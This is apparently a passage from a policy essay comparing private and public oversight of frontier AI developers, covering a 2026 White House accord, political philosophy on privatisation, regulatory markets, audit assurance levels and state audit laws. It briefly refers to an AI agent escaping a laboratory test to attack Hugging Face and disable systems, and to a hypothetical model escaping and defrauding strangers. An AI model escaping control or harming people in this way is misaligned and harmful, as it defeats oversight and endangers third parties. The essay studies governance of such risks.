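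UL's early years support an important part of the case for private oversight. Private organisations built the expertise, wrote usable standards and won buyers' trust without a government telling them to. Officials later adopted a system that already worked. But the electrical code followed only three years after the laboratory opened, so the mark was in use without it for only a short time, and we cannot tell from this history how many unsafe products would have stayed on sale if no law had ever required approval.

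Electrical fires and AI accidents also differ in ways that matter to insurers. Fires were common and mostly small compared with an insurer's funds, so insurers could steadily learn from claims which products were dangerous. AI developers replace their models within months, serious accidents have been few, and one flaw could harm many policyholders on the same day. Insurers might therefore exclude AI from their policies. Fire insurers could not avoid electricity so easily, because their customers were already installing it in insured buildings.

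### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the closest thing the United States has to a national arrangement for private oversight of AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI, now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

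The accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not break into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
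3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of both the internal team and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The monitoring is part of the duty of safety, and the other three layers oversee it. The accord therefore addresses a common complaint about self-regulation, that the engineers who build a system should not be the only people who judge it. The National Law Review notes that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already use much the same arrangement of internal controls, independent tests and board supervision.

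The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not legally binding. It contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They also say they are committed to the controls whether or not anyone requires them.

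The administration had several reasons for preferring this to regulation. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said the United States was "leading by a lot". He saw "tremendous self-policing" among the companies. He also argued that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation, as Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported.

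The point about America's lead supports his case less than it seems to. A country that is far ahead can spend a few weeks on an inspection, and delay does the most harm when the race is close. The point about existing powers is stronger, because a company that commits a crime with an AI model is still subject to the law. But the Justice Department and the FBI mostly investigate after someone has broken the law, and neither routinely inspects AI tests for safety.

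Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord has a precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that, according to Crowell & Moring, President Biden negotiated with AI companies in July and September 2023. Judging how well companies keep such promises requires the evidence on self-restraint.

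### The deadlines of December 3

The accord had no timetable when the companies signed it. In October, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force took it up. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force and, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, runs its working group on the accord.

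On December 3, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates, according to a Reuters report on the White House's statement, carried by the Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting technical controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls. They "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

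Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems fair, because a company without an auditor on January 1 will have missed a deadline it accepted in front of the White House, and journalists can ask about it.

It is easy to check whether a company met the deadlines, but not how well the work was done. A company could hire an auditor on time and show it very little. Oddly, the deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the one for minimum standards, so an auditor may start work with nothing definite to measure the company against. Because the standards are internal, a company that passes its audit may have met only a test it set for itself.

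### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised something more demanding than an ordinary audit. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, proposed embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations and work inside a developer. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month.

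Embedding evaluators with the developer would address one of the main weaknesses of the Hugging Face investigation, that METR and Redwood Research could only reconstruct events afterwards. An evaluator already embedded in June might have seen the alarm the day it sounded and asked why the run was continuing. Embedding combines the developer's knowledge and speed with an outsider's judgement, so it is probably the strongest form of private oversight available.

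It is unclear how far the two companies have carried out the pledge. Meeting the December deadlines would not show that they had, because a company can satisfy the accord with an auditor who visits occasionally and never has a desk there. The terms also matter, since an evaluator who can attend any meeting, read internal messages and warn the public can provide much more oversight than one who sees only selected tests and needs permission to publish. Because the commitment is voluntary, the developer can set these terms and can also end the arrangement.

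### How much of the duty this covers

These arrangements help inspection more than the other four functions of oversight. If the companies keep their word, an internal team, an outside auditor and, at two of the companies, an embedded evaluator will all examine the same controls. But the inspectors will have no legal right of entry, and the company will choose them and in most cases pay them. Judging whether auditors stay honest on those terms requires evidence from other industries.

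The companies also set standards, individually and together, since the accord commits them to meet regularly on best practice. The people a lax standard would harm have no seat at those meetings, and neither do smaller competitors. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. The *Allied Tube* case shows that the worry is plausible. Steel producers packed a meeting of the association behind the electrical code with 230 recruits, who helped defeat a proposal to allow plastic conduit, a rival product, by 394 votes to 390.

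The company decides whether a test or a release goes ahead. A board committee could refuse permission, and its members are further removed from the project than the engineers are. But the accord does not require them to refuse, even when an auditor reports a serious problem. The June order gives government officials 30 days of access but no veto.

Nobody can compel a company to comply with the accord as such. The task force has warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, as Stan reports. A defender of the accord could point to the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might treat a broken public promise as deception. That would give the accord some legal force, though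 a promise that a company "will aim" to do something is hard to break. The private arrangement would then rely on a public body for enforcement.

The accord does least for the people at risk. The board committee answers to the company and its shareholders, and the auditor reports to the committee. The task force is planning a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and hacks, so officials may learn more than they do now. But the accord does not require a company to publish an audit, or even to tell the public that an auditor has found something wrong. If a hospital lost its computers to an escaped agent, the accord would give it no right to read the auditor's report on the company responsible.

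## The case that only a public body can do it

The White House accord gives the people at risk from AI no say in how much risk the companies take. Many people conclude that oversight belongs to the state, for one of two reasons. One is that the state has the task and the means to carry it out, in which case it could hand the task over if someone else proved better at it. The other is that a private organisation could not discharge the duty even if its work were better than any agency's. A run of excellent private audits would therefore weaken only the first argument.

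### The lifeguard on a crowded beach

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, provides a philosophical basis for the first argument. He argues that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, so states do not fundamentally owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners, even though they seem to. In his account, a special duty is a general duty that a community has assigned to someone in particular so that it gets done.

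In his example, a swimmer is drowning in front of hundreds of people. Nobody on the beach is obviously the nearest or the strongest swimmer, and if they all dived in, they would get in each other's way and several might drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the duty to rescue falls on her. She may have got the job because she swims well, but her special duty comes from her appointment, not her ability. Unless she is grossly incompetent, everyone else should leave the rescue to her.

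Goodin compares national borders to the way a hospital assigns patients to doctors. Patients do better with one doctor each than with a small share of every doctor's time, and he thinks people likewise do better when a particular state looks after them.

In Goodin's model, a state is a plausible lifeguard for AI. It can give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory uninvited, and its rules can bind every developer on its territory, including one that would never invite METR. But these are only reasons to appoint the state, and they could change. Goodin says that replacing incompetent appointees is perfectly proper. A defender of private oversight can therefore accept his whole model and still argue that governments know too little about AI to keep the job.

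However, Goodin treats the decision to reassign a duty as one for a different forum. A bystander who thinks the lifeguard is slow does not become the lifeguard by diving in first. Similarly, a developer that knows more than the regulator has a good reason to ask for the task, but does not acquire it just by starting to do it. In a democracy, the legislature presumably decides whether to transfer it. A defender of private oversight could reply that many assignments come from convention or historical accident, as Goodin allows, and that years of self-regulation may amount to such a convention. But a convention needs fairly general acceptance, and the American states that have passed laws on AI audits have evidently not accepted this one.

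### Acts that only the state can perform

The legal theorists Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel make the argument of principle. Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Inherently Public Goods*, claim that private entities cannot provide certain goods "even in principle". Their main cases are criminal punishment and war. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, sets out their reasoning in detail, although he rejects it. Applied to punishment, it has six steps:

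1. The value of some acts depends on who performs them. Punishing a wrongdoer is partly a way of condemning what he did, and this works only if the condemnation comes from the appropriate agent.
2. For a crime, the appropriate agent is the state, so punishment must be the state's own act.
3. What a person does counts as the state's act only if she defers to the state's judgement. If she follows her own judgement, she may do the task well, but the act is hers.
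4. The state cannot give instructions for every decision. Deference therefore requires a community of people who work out together what the public interest demands, and who remain open to guidance and intervention by politicians.
5. People who work in this way are public officials. Private contractors normally are not, because their contract gives them an area in which they may decide for themselves and a right to keep the state out of it.
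6. A contractor who locks up a prisoner therefore does not punish him, however well the contractor runs the prison.

The conclusion is stronger than the usual complaint that private prisons are cruel or badly run. If the argument is right, better contracts and more monitoring would not help, and a charity could not punish anyone either.

The Israeli Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2009, when it struck down a law that allowed private prisons. According to Volokh, the court held that a company with economic motives would violate the inmates' human rights even if it treated them exactly as a public prison would. American courts instead give inmates of private prisons the same constitutional rights as other inmates and otherwise attach little importance to who runs the prison.

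The first step is open to doubt. People who think punishment is meant to deter crime have no reason to care who expresses the condemnation, since a private prison might deter just as well. Dorfman and Harel also limit their claim about war to wars that a state fights for its own interests, such as wars of self-defence. They think others may also fight humanitarian interventions, because their purpose does not depend on the state.

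Volokh's main objection is to the fifth step. Dorfman and Harel define officials by how they work rather than by who employs them. They concede that a private company's staff could count as officials if the company gave up its own purposes and deferred to the state in everything related to the task, but they call this "fantastic". Volokh thinks it could be ordinary business. A government can insist on a right to intervene at any time and to end the contract without paying damages, and some company will agree for a high enough price.

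He also points to independent agencies such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which make and enforce rules while the law shields their members from politicians. Dorfman and Harel accept these agencies as public, because a political community may have good reasons to keep politicians out of some decisions. Volokh replies that if an agency can be public without political guidance, a contractor can too. Dorfman and Harel answer that an agency's officials hold a mandate that the public can withdraw, whereas a contractor holds a right against the public. But withdrawing the mandate may mean amending a statute, which can be harder than letting a contract lapse.

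Volokh seems right that the difference depends largely on the terms of the contract. This matters for AI because its regulator would probably need both outside experts and some protection from politicians. A private auditor whom the state could direct and dismiss at will might meet Dorfman and Harel's conditions, but one whom a developer hires under the White House accord clearly would not, because the state isn't a party to the contract.

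### Rule by another person's will

Cordelli (2024), a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, defends a broader argument in *The Privatized State*, a reply to critics of her 2020 book of the same name. She asks what gives anyone the authority to change other people's rights and duties, rather than trying to list the goods that only a state can provide.

Cordelli's answer comes from Kant. If two neighbours in a place with no courts disagree about their boundary, each may judge honestly, but neither has any reason to treat the other's judgement as binding. If the stronger neighbour builds a fence, the weaker one has to live by his decision, even if the fence is fairly placed. For Cordelli, people are free only when they do not depend on another person's private will in this way. They need a state that settles their rights through a will that all citizens share, which for her means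 a democratic one.

The people who apply laws still have to make many decisions of their own, so good laws are not enough. If they make these decisions for private reasons, citizens are again subject to someone else's will. Cordelli illustrates this with lawmakers who have a mandate to pass a law that creates 1,000 jobs. Wealthy donors promise them future benefits for passing a law that happens to do this, and the lawmakers pass it only because of that promise. The law creates the jobs, but the donors change their minds and give the lawmakers nothing. Cordelli says the lawmakers carried out the donors' will, even though the citizens got what they asked for.

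Competition does not solve the problem either. A person who depends on a philanthropist is not free in Cordelli's sense, even though the philanthropist only adds to her options. If she can choose among ten philanthropists, she can leave an abusive one more easily, but she still depends on what private people decide to give.

Nobody can check officials' private reasons, so Cordelli looks at institutions that make it easier for officials to set those reasons aside, such as a duty of loyalty, secure tenure and limits on lobbying. Volokh objects that public employees have interests of their own, and that a contract or a statute can restrain a private organisation's purposes. A legislature could, for example, give a private auditor secure funding and a duty of loyalty to the public, and forbid it to sell anything to developers. The more such protections it added, the more the auditor would resemble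 a public agency in all but name. Cordelli's argument would still count heavily against an ordinary commercial auditor, whose owners expect it to consider the value of the next contract.

### From prisons to AI

Prisons and armies use force on people, while much of the oversight of AI consists of reading logs and running tests. The two arguments of principle therefore apply much more to some of the five functions of oversight than to others.

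These arguments are weakest for inspection. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model succeeds in three out of ten simulated attacks on a hospital's network. Who ran the test does not affect whether the finding is correct, and a second team can repeat the test. Measuring the model does not condemn anyone or change anyone's rights. It is more like Dorfman and Harel's example of humanitarian war than their example of punishment, because finding out whether a model is dangerous is a purpose that does not depend on the state. Entering a laboratory against the developer's wishes does override the developer's rights, so a public body would have to authorise the entry, although a private expert could then carry out the inspection.

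Setting standards includes some technical work, such as deciding how many attacks to simulate and how to score them. But no test can establish whether three successes out of ten are too many, especially if the same model also helps hospitals find weaknesses in their own defences. Reasonable people will disagree about how much danger the benefit justifies. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) observe that governments and AI companies both promise to serve the public interest, but that there is no agreement on what it requires. They think this makes it more important to know who decides and how others can challenge the decision.

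Some developers have asked the public for help with such choices. Cohen and Suzor report that Anthropic recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and that Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. These exercises may well improve the rules, but the company can still choose the questions and decide whether to follow the answers. On Cordelli's view, the public therefore still depends on the company's will, much as the poor depend on a generous philanthropist.

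A developer might object that private people constantly make decisions that affect others. Landowners decide who may cross their fields, and Volokh points out that the law lets them use some force against trespassers. Dorfman and Harel do not count this as governing, because landowners do not claim to act in everyone's name. The developer can say that it, too, is only deciding what to do with its own computers.

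This is a good defence of most software. It is weaker when a developer's decision exposes strangers to severe harm that they can neither see nor avoid, because the developer, like the neighbour who builds the fence, is then deciding for itself how much danger others must bear. Drivers also endanger strangers, but under traffic laws that a legislature has made. This suggests that a public body has to set the limits of acceptable risk but need not make every decision within them.

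The argument of principle is stronger for permission. Whoever issues a permit for a dangerous test usually predicts that the test is unlikely to hurt anyone and declares that the community accepts the remaining risk. If a permit is only a prediction, the best forecaster should issue it, whether public or private. But only someone who can speak for the community can declare that it accepts a risk, for much the same reason Dorfman and Harel give about condemning a crime. A permit also changes people's legal position, which is Cordelli's main concern, since the developer may now do something the law previously forbade. A public agency could rely on a private auditor's forecast, but it would have to decide for itself whether to accept the risk.

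Punishing a developer for a crime is the function closest to Dorfman and Harel's own example. Other kinds of pressure are harder to classify. A fire insurer that refuses to cover a building with unlisted wiring is only declining to do business with the owner, which is not punishment. Stopping a dangerous test is prevention rather than punishment, and the law sometimes lets private people use force for prevention. Volokh's examples are a citizen's arrest and a shopkeeper who detains a suspected thief. He also complains that Dorfman and Harel never say exactly which goods are inherently public. Their theory therefore does not clearly rule out letting an evaluator inside a laboratory halt a test in an emergency, with a public official reviewing the decision soon afterwards.

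### Answering to the people at risk

The argument from democratic legitimacy mainly concerns the last of the five functions. It holds that people who must live with a decision about risk should be able to challenge it and, if necessary, replace whoever made it. A private auditor can publish its reports and hold public meetings, but the people at risk cannot vote it out.

Voters cannot remove a regulator's staff either. They can only elect politicians, who may appoint the head of the agency, who directs the staff. Cordelli thinks this chain is too weak to justify all the discretion officials have. As Volokh describes her proposal, agencies would have boards that include members of the public, chosen by lot from the people a rule affects. Experts would still write the rules after public hearings, but these members could veto a rule that ignored an important interest. If Cordelli is right, moving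 AI oversight from developers to an ordinary government agency would not be enough to make it legitimate.

Cohen and Suzor place less weight on who does the overseeing. They argue that people need the capacity to organise, a separation of powers among decision-makers, and independent sources of information. Companies could introduce some of these safeguards, while others would require legislation. However, a legal right to challenge a company's decisions is harder to remove than one granted by the company, which can usually withdraw it, perhaps just when a challenge threatens an important release.

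The democratic argument is also weaker when harm crosses national borders. Agents that escape from a laboratory in California could disable a hospital in Toronto, but Canadians do not elect American officials. Goodin discusses a similar problem with nuclear power. When he wrote, American law limited the liability of a civilian reactor's operator to $560 million. Congress could accept that limit for Americans but not for Canadians, and he argues that if a reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada, international law would not have recognised it as a limit on what Canadians could recover.

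An American permit for an AI test would have the same defect, because the US government can accept the risk on behalf of Americans but not Canadians. This does not help the case for private oversight, since a developer in California has no better claim to speak for Canadians than Congress does. But a national agency would meet only part of what the democratic argument requires, and the rest would need some agreement between countries.

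### Heath's reply

The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks arguments of principle have taken over too much of the debate about privatisation. He accepts them for a few "core" operations of the state, but finds them unhelpful in most of the disputed cases. He supports the welfare state and thinks some privatisations were foolish, but he calls others "anodyne", meaning that a reasonable person should not object to them.

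One of Heath's examples is a dispute in Canada, where most people get their health insurance from the government but their care from private providers. When some radiologists bought MRI scanners and opened clinics outside the hospitals, critics attacked this as privatisation. The government of Ontario eventually spent more than $30 million to bring the machines back into the hospitals. Heath says this did nothing to shorten waiting times, and he sees no reason to care who owns a scanner if public insurance pays for every citizen to use it.

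Heath distinguishes who pays for a service from who provides it. A government can privatise payment by charging users for a service that its own staff still provide, or it can privatise provision, as when a city pays a contractor to collect rubbish. Heath judges each change mainly by its efficiency, and thinks the state should step in where a market would fail. O'Neill (2023), in *Public Provision in Democratic Societies*, finds the distinction useful but opposes many of the privatisations that Heath would accept.

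In AI oversight, too, the state could privatise either the funding or the work without privatising the other. A tax could pay for private evaluators, or fees from developers could pay for government inspectors. The White House accord privatises both, since the developer pays a private auditor.

Heath's approach supports this arrangement less than it might seem to. Markets work best when buyers benefit from a good product and can tell whether it is good. An AI developer gains something from a strict audit, but much of the benefit goes to strangers who do not pay for it and may never see the report. Economists would call this a market failure, because the developer has too little reason to pay to protect others. Someone who judges privatisation only by its results could therefore oppose the accord without accepting anything from Kant.

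Heath also disagrees less with his opponents about AI than their general positions suggest. *Elements for a Normative Theory of Privatization* (Claassen 2023) quotes his phrase "core coercive apparatus" for the parts of the state that philosophers have concentrated on, such as courts and prisons. Punishing a developer is part of that apparatus, and forbidding a test probably is too. The dispute is about inspection and technical standards, and Heath would ask who does them best.

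### What a case-by-case judgement can miss

Claassen agrees with Heath that results should decide most cases, but considers efficiency too narrow a measure. He first asks whether justice requires the state to ensure that everyone has the good in question. If it does, he compares how public and private provision affect freedom of choice, equality and efficiency. He then considers what kind of market would actually develop, and how users and other citizens could make their views heard. He leaves the final decision to a democratically legitimate body.

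This test is harder for private AI audits to pass than for many other privatisations. The people at risk do not choose the auditor, so freedom of choice, which is often a strong argument for markets, is a weak one here. The market would also be unusual, because a handful of very large companies would buy nearly all the audits.

O'Neill objects that judging a system by its efficiency can overlook how people stand in relation to one another. He imagines a parent who budgets time, money and attention, then gives each of four children vouchers to claim a share. The system might be efficient, and it treats the children equally in one sense, but it is a poor way to show them equal love. O'Neill uses the example to defend public services, and it applies less directly to AI. But a developer could protect strangers well while giving them no say in what it does to them, and counting the accidents prevented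 would not show that they had no say.

Cordelli's main reply to Heath is about the combined effect of outsourcing, which someone who approved each contract separately could miss. A state loses very little by outsourcing one inspection, but if it outsources most of them, its experts leave for better-paid private jobs, and the officials who remain may no longer be able to choose a competent contractor or tell whether it did the work. The companies can use their money and the state's dependence on them to resist new rules. Citizens who rarely deal with public institutions may also lose interest in how they are run.

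*Repoliticizing Privatization* (2024) reaches a related conclusion using Heath's method. It argues that private companies can be expected to produce larger gains than state-owned ones but to spread them less equally. A consistent case-by-case approach would therefore still need a political view of how privatisations affect what the state can achieve.

These objections depend on facts about how governments and markets behave. As Volokh insists, a government that saw the danger could write better contracts and spend more on monitoring. Cordelli's argument about scale is therefore contingent, like Goodin's, though her argument about private will is not. Contingent arguments need not be weak. In remarks on Dorfman and Harel quoted by the legal review site Jotwell, the legal philosopher John Gardner warned against searching for functions that are essentially public. He thought the important question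 was whether companies could compete with the state at governing. In his view, a company may deliver each service better than the state does, but transferring many services can gradually replace democratic oversight with oversight by the rich.

The argument about scale is especially relevant to AI because the state has less expertise in AI than in running prisons. A government that hires a company to run one prison usually still runs others itself, so it has experienced staff who can judge the contractor's work. The leading experts on the most capable AI models, however, mostly work for the companies that build them. Cordelli thinks that where the state has already privatised its functions, private organisations have provisional permission to act, on condition that they are committed to ending the arrangement. By analogy, METR could go on investigating incidents while it supported the creation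 of a public inspectorate, but a developer that lobbied to keep regulators away could not claim the same permission.

A government could satisfy most of the argument of principle by buying every measurement from private evaluators and having its own officials issue the permits. But officials who could not tell a careful measurement from a careless one would in practice approve whatever the evaluators recommended. To make the decision themselves, officials would need enough expertise to question the evaluators, repeat some of their tests and sometimes reject their advice.

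## The case for private auditors licensed by the state

Officials who know too little about AI to oversee its developers might still be able to oversee private specialists who know enough to do so. The state would decide how much risk is acceptable, and licensed private organisations would work out how to keep developers within that limit. Several proposals, and now some laws, follow this plan. They differ mainly in whether developers have to take part and in what powers the private organisations have over them.

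### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out the most ambitious version. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments make companies buy oversight from competing private regulators. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, either as numbers or as principles. It might require self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, for example.
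2. Private organisations, which may or may not seek a profit, devise ways of achieving those outcomes and apply for licences. The government licenses those whose methods appear to work.
3. The law requires each company to sign a contract with a licensed regulator. The company can choose among several and can switch later.
4. The regulator turns the outcomes into detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations.
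5. The government keeps checking the regulators' results. It can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, applies the scheme to biological weapons. The government might require that an AI model not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop such a weapon than it already is with existing tools. A private regulator would design tests for this and run them on its clients' models. A developer in good standing with its regulator would also be in good standing with the government, while a developer that hired no regulator would face penalties.

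These regulators would have more power than ordinary auditors, since they could write rules and collect fines. They would compete on cost and convenience but not, in theory, on strictness, because every licensee would have to achieve the same outcomes.

### The technical and democratic deficits

Hadfield and Clark prefer licensed private auditors to the alternatives for two reasons. The first is that government lacks technical knowledge. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but much of the knowledge about the most capable AI models stays inside the companies that build them. There is also no settled science of how to test a model. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report the results of certain safety tests but did not specify which tests to run.

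In their view, hiring more engineers would not be enough, because someone has to invent the tools of oversight, such as software that continuously monitors a developer's systems. They expect investors to pay for these inventions if there is a market for them. They assert, without much evidence, that public agencies are bad at inventing such tools.

The second reason is that self-regulation gives the public too little say. Governments that lack technical knowledge tend to leave the details to industry bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Employees of the companies that will use ISO's standards write most of them, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark think this is acceptable for steam boilers, since everyone agrees that boilers should not explode. They think it is less acceptable for moral questions, such as when an algorithm discriminates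 unfairly. ISO published a technical report on that question in 2021.

Regulatory markets would return such choices to the government, but only if the government precisely specifies the outcomes it wants. If it asks for a "reasonably low" number of accidents, the private regulator decides what number is reasonable. Legislators who cannot agree on a number may be tempted to set a vague target like this.

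The scheme could also ease the problem of harm that crosses borders. Each country would license only the regulators it trusts, and a developer would need a regulator licensed in every country where it wants to do business. Canada could insist on its own limits without negotiating a treaty. However, its leverage would come from controlling access to the Canadian market, so it would have little power over an American laboratory testing a model it never intends to sell.

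### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, borrows heavily from Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could ask one of them for certification and would then undergo an audit every year. In return, nobody could bring a tort suit (a civil claim for injury or damage) against the developer over what its customers did with its models.

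Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which do not compensate the victims of fraud committed by phone. He also worries that without such protection, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first safety standards, working from individual, unusual cases. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive roughly half of the money paid out, compared with an estimated 85% or so under a federal scheme for people injured by vaccines.

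The protection would not cover harm a developer causes through its own use of a model. Ball's example, published more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, is an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. He thinks OpenAI should probably be liable for that. Certification would still be relevant to such a test, because he wants the private bodies to examine a company's internal practices as well as the models it sells.

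The bargain is harder on the victims of misuse. A hacker rarely has the money to pay for the damage, so a hospital that cannot sue the developer may recover nothing. The developer also loses a financial reason to prevent misuse, and the private body's standards have to replace it. To soften this, Ball suggests that the protection could end above an amount of damage such as $500 million, or that a court could presume a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

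Another difficulty is that the scheme gives lawmakers a reason to leave bad law alone, as the policy researcher Anton Leicht pointed out in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (The Dispatch, 2025). Developers will accept audits in exchange for protection only if they fear being sued, so a legislature that made the law on AI accidents clearer and fairer would weaken their incentive to join.

### Four levels of assurance

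A licence determines who may audit a developer, but not how deep the audit must go. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
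| AAL-2 | Months; some access to the models' internals, company records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and nobody is lying | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; every model, and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; includes checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Very little, even if the company is trying to deceive | Several million dollars a year |

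They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The cost estimates are loose, but even the highest are small for companies of this size. Giving up control over what the auditor sees is harder for a developer than paying for the audit.

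The investigations at OpenAI lacked powers that auditors would have at these levels. An AAL-2 audit would examine records of how staff handle alarms and make decisions, the kind of evidence needed to judge why the test continued after June 27. At AAL-3, OpenAI could not have excluded that question from the audit. Brundage and colleagues also warn against "portfolio blindness", or auditing a company's best-known product while missing a more dangerous system elsewhere in the company. Such an audit could miss the internal research model behind most of the July attack.

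They want private organisations to do most of this work, partly because they too doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. They also think it is safer to divide power over AI among several institutions, since the government will already control regulation, enforcement and military uses.

But they reject a purely private system, which they fear would decline into "compliance theater". Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, and penalise negligent audits. A separate non-profit body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants who audit companies listed on American stock exchanges.

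Many of the people behind these proposals have a stake in the outcome. Clark helped found a company that the rules would cover, and Hadfield was advising OpenAI when they published their paper. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which assess AI systems or could expand into doing so. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a policy organisation that sponsored a California bill based on the same idea. Their arguments may still be right, but all the proposals leave a large role for private organisations.

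### California and Illinois

SB 813, the bill that Fathom sponsored, originally offered developers a full shield against tort claims, much as Ball recommends. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, offers much less. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a court may treat the fact that a company was audited under the law as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. Nobody yet knows how much this will help a developer in court.

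Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. The two laws create two tiers of auditor, and AB 1405 sets up the lower one. From January 1, 2029, auditors in California must register with the state's Government Operations Agency before selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. Applicants must describe their services, qualifications and procedures. This is closer to registering a business than to passing an examination, though the agency can remove auditors from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

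Independence rules also bar registered auditors from taking on an audit if a financial, business or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and from reviewing their own earlier work. Someone who had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. California evidently does not regard an ordinary fee from the developer as a disqualifying interest, since it expects auditors to advertise and sell their services.

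The upper tier, under SB 813, is optional. An auditor that shows the agency it has expertise in AI risks can become an Independent Verification Organization, or IVO. It must then report every year on its methods, governance and any funding that bears on its independence, and the agency can suspend or end its status.

California has built the licensing part of a regulatory market, but neither law requires developers to have an audit. The state also has not set outcomes for IVOs to achieve, so it can judge an IVO's expertise and methods but has no official measure of whether the IVO's clients are safe enough.

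Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, a step California avoided, so a developer cannot skip an audit just because it expects a bad report. But requiring audits also makes the choice of auditor more important, because a developer that volunteers for an audit may want a respected auditor to impress customers or a court, while one that is only obeying the law may want the cheapest and least troublesome.

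Newsom soon tried to speed up the process with an executive order on September 18, which gives the agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. Mondaq gives two different dates for opening the register of auditors, May 1 and December 1, 2027. The order also directed the agency to consult national experts and send the governor recommendations by November 16, 2026, on whether to place IVOs inside developers' laboratories, have IVOs verify developers' safety plans and risk assessments, and create a government-verified "kill switch".

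These dates fit badly with the White House accord, under which six companies are supposed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. The companies will have to choose them at least four months before California's deadline for defining a qualified auditor, and a year before Illinois requires any audits. By the time the states begin enforcing their standards, the developers may already have auditors they are comfortable with.

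### Shopping for a lenient auditor

The main objection to all these designs is that a developer that can choose its auditor will choose a lenient one. Auditors would then be tempted to relax their standards a little to avoid losing clients to competitors.

The temptation depends on how many clients there are. Hadfield and Clark imagine 1,000 companies sharing 5 or 10 regulators. With 10, each regulator has about 100 clients and can risk losing one. But only six companies signed the White House accord. If three auditors shared those six equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would cost an auditor half of this business. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market with only two or three developers could hardly support competing regulators, and six is not many more. A small market also weakens their argument that a government would find it easier to watch a few regulators than many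 companies.

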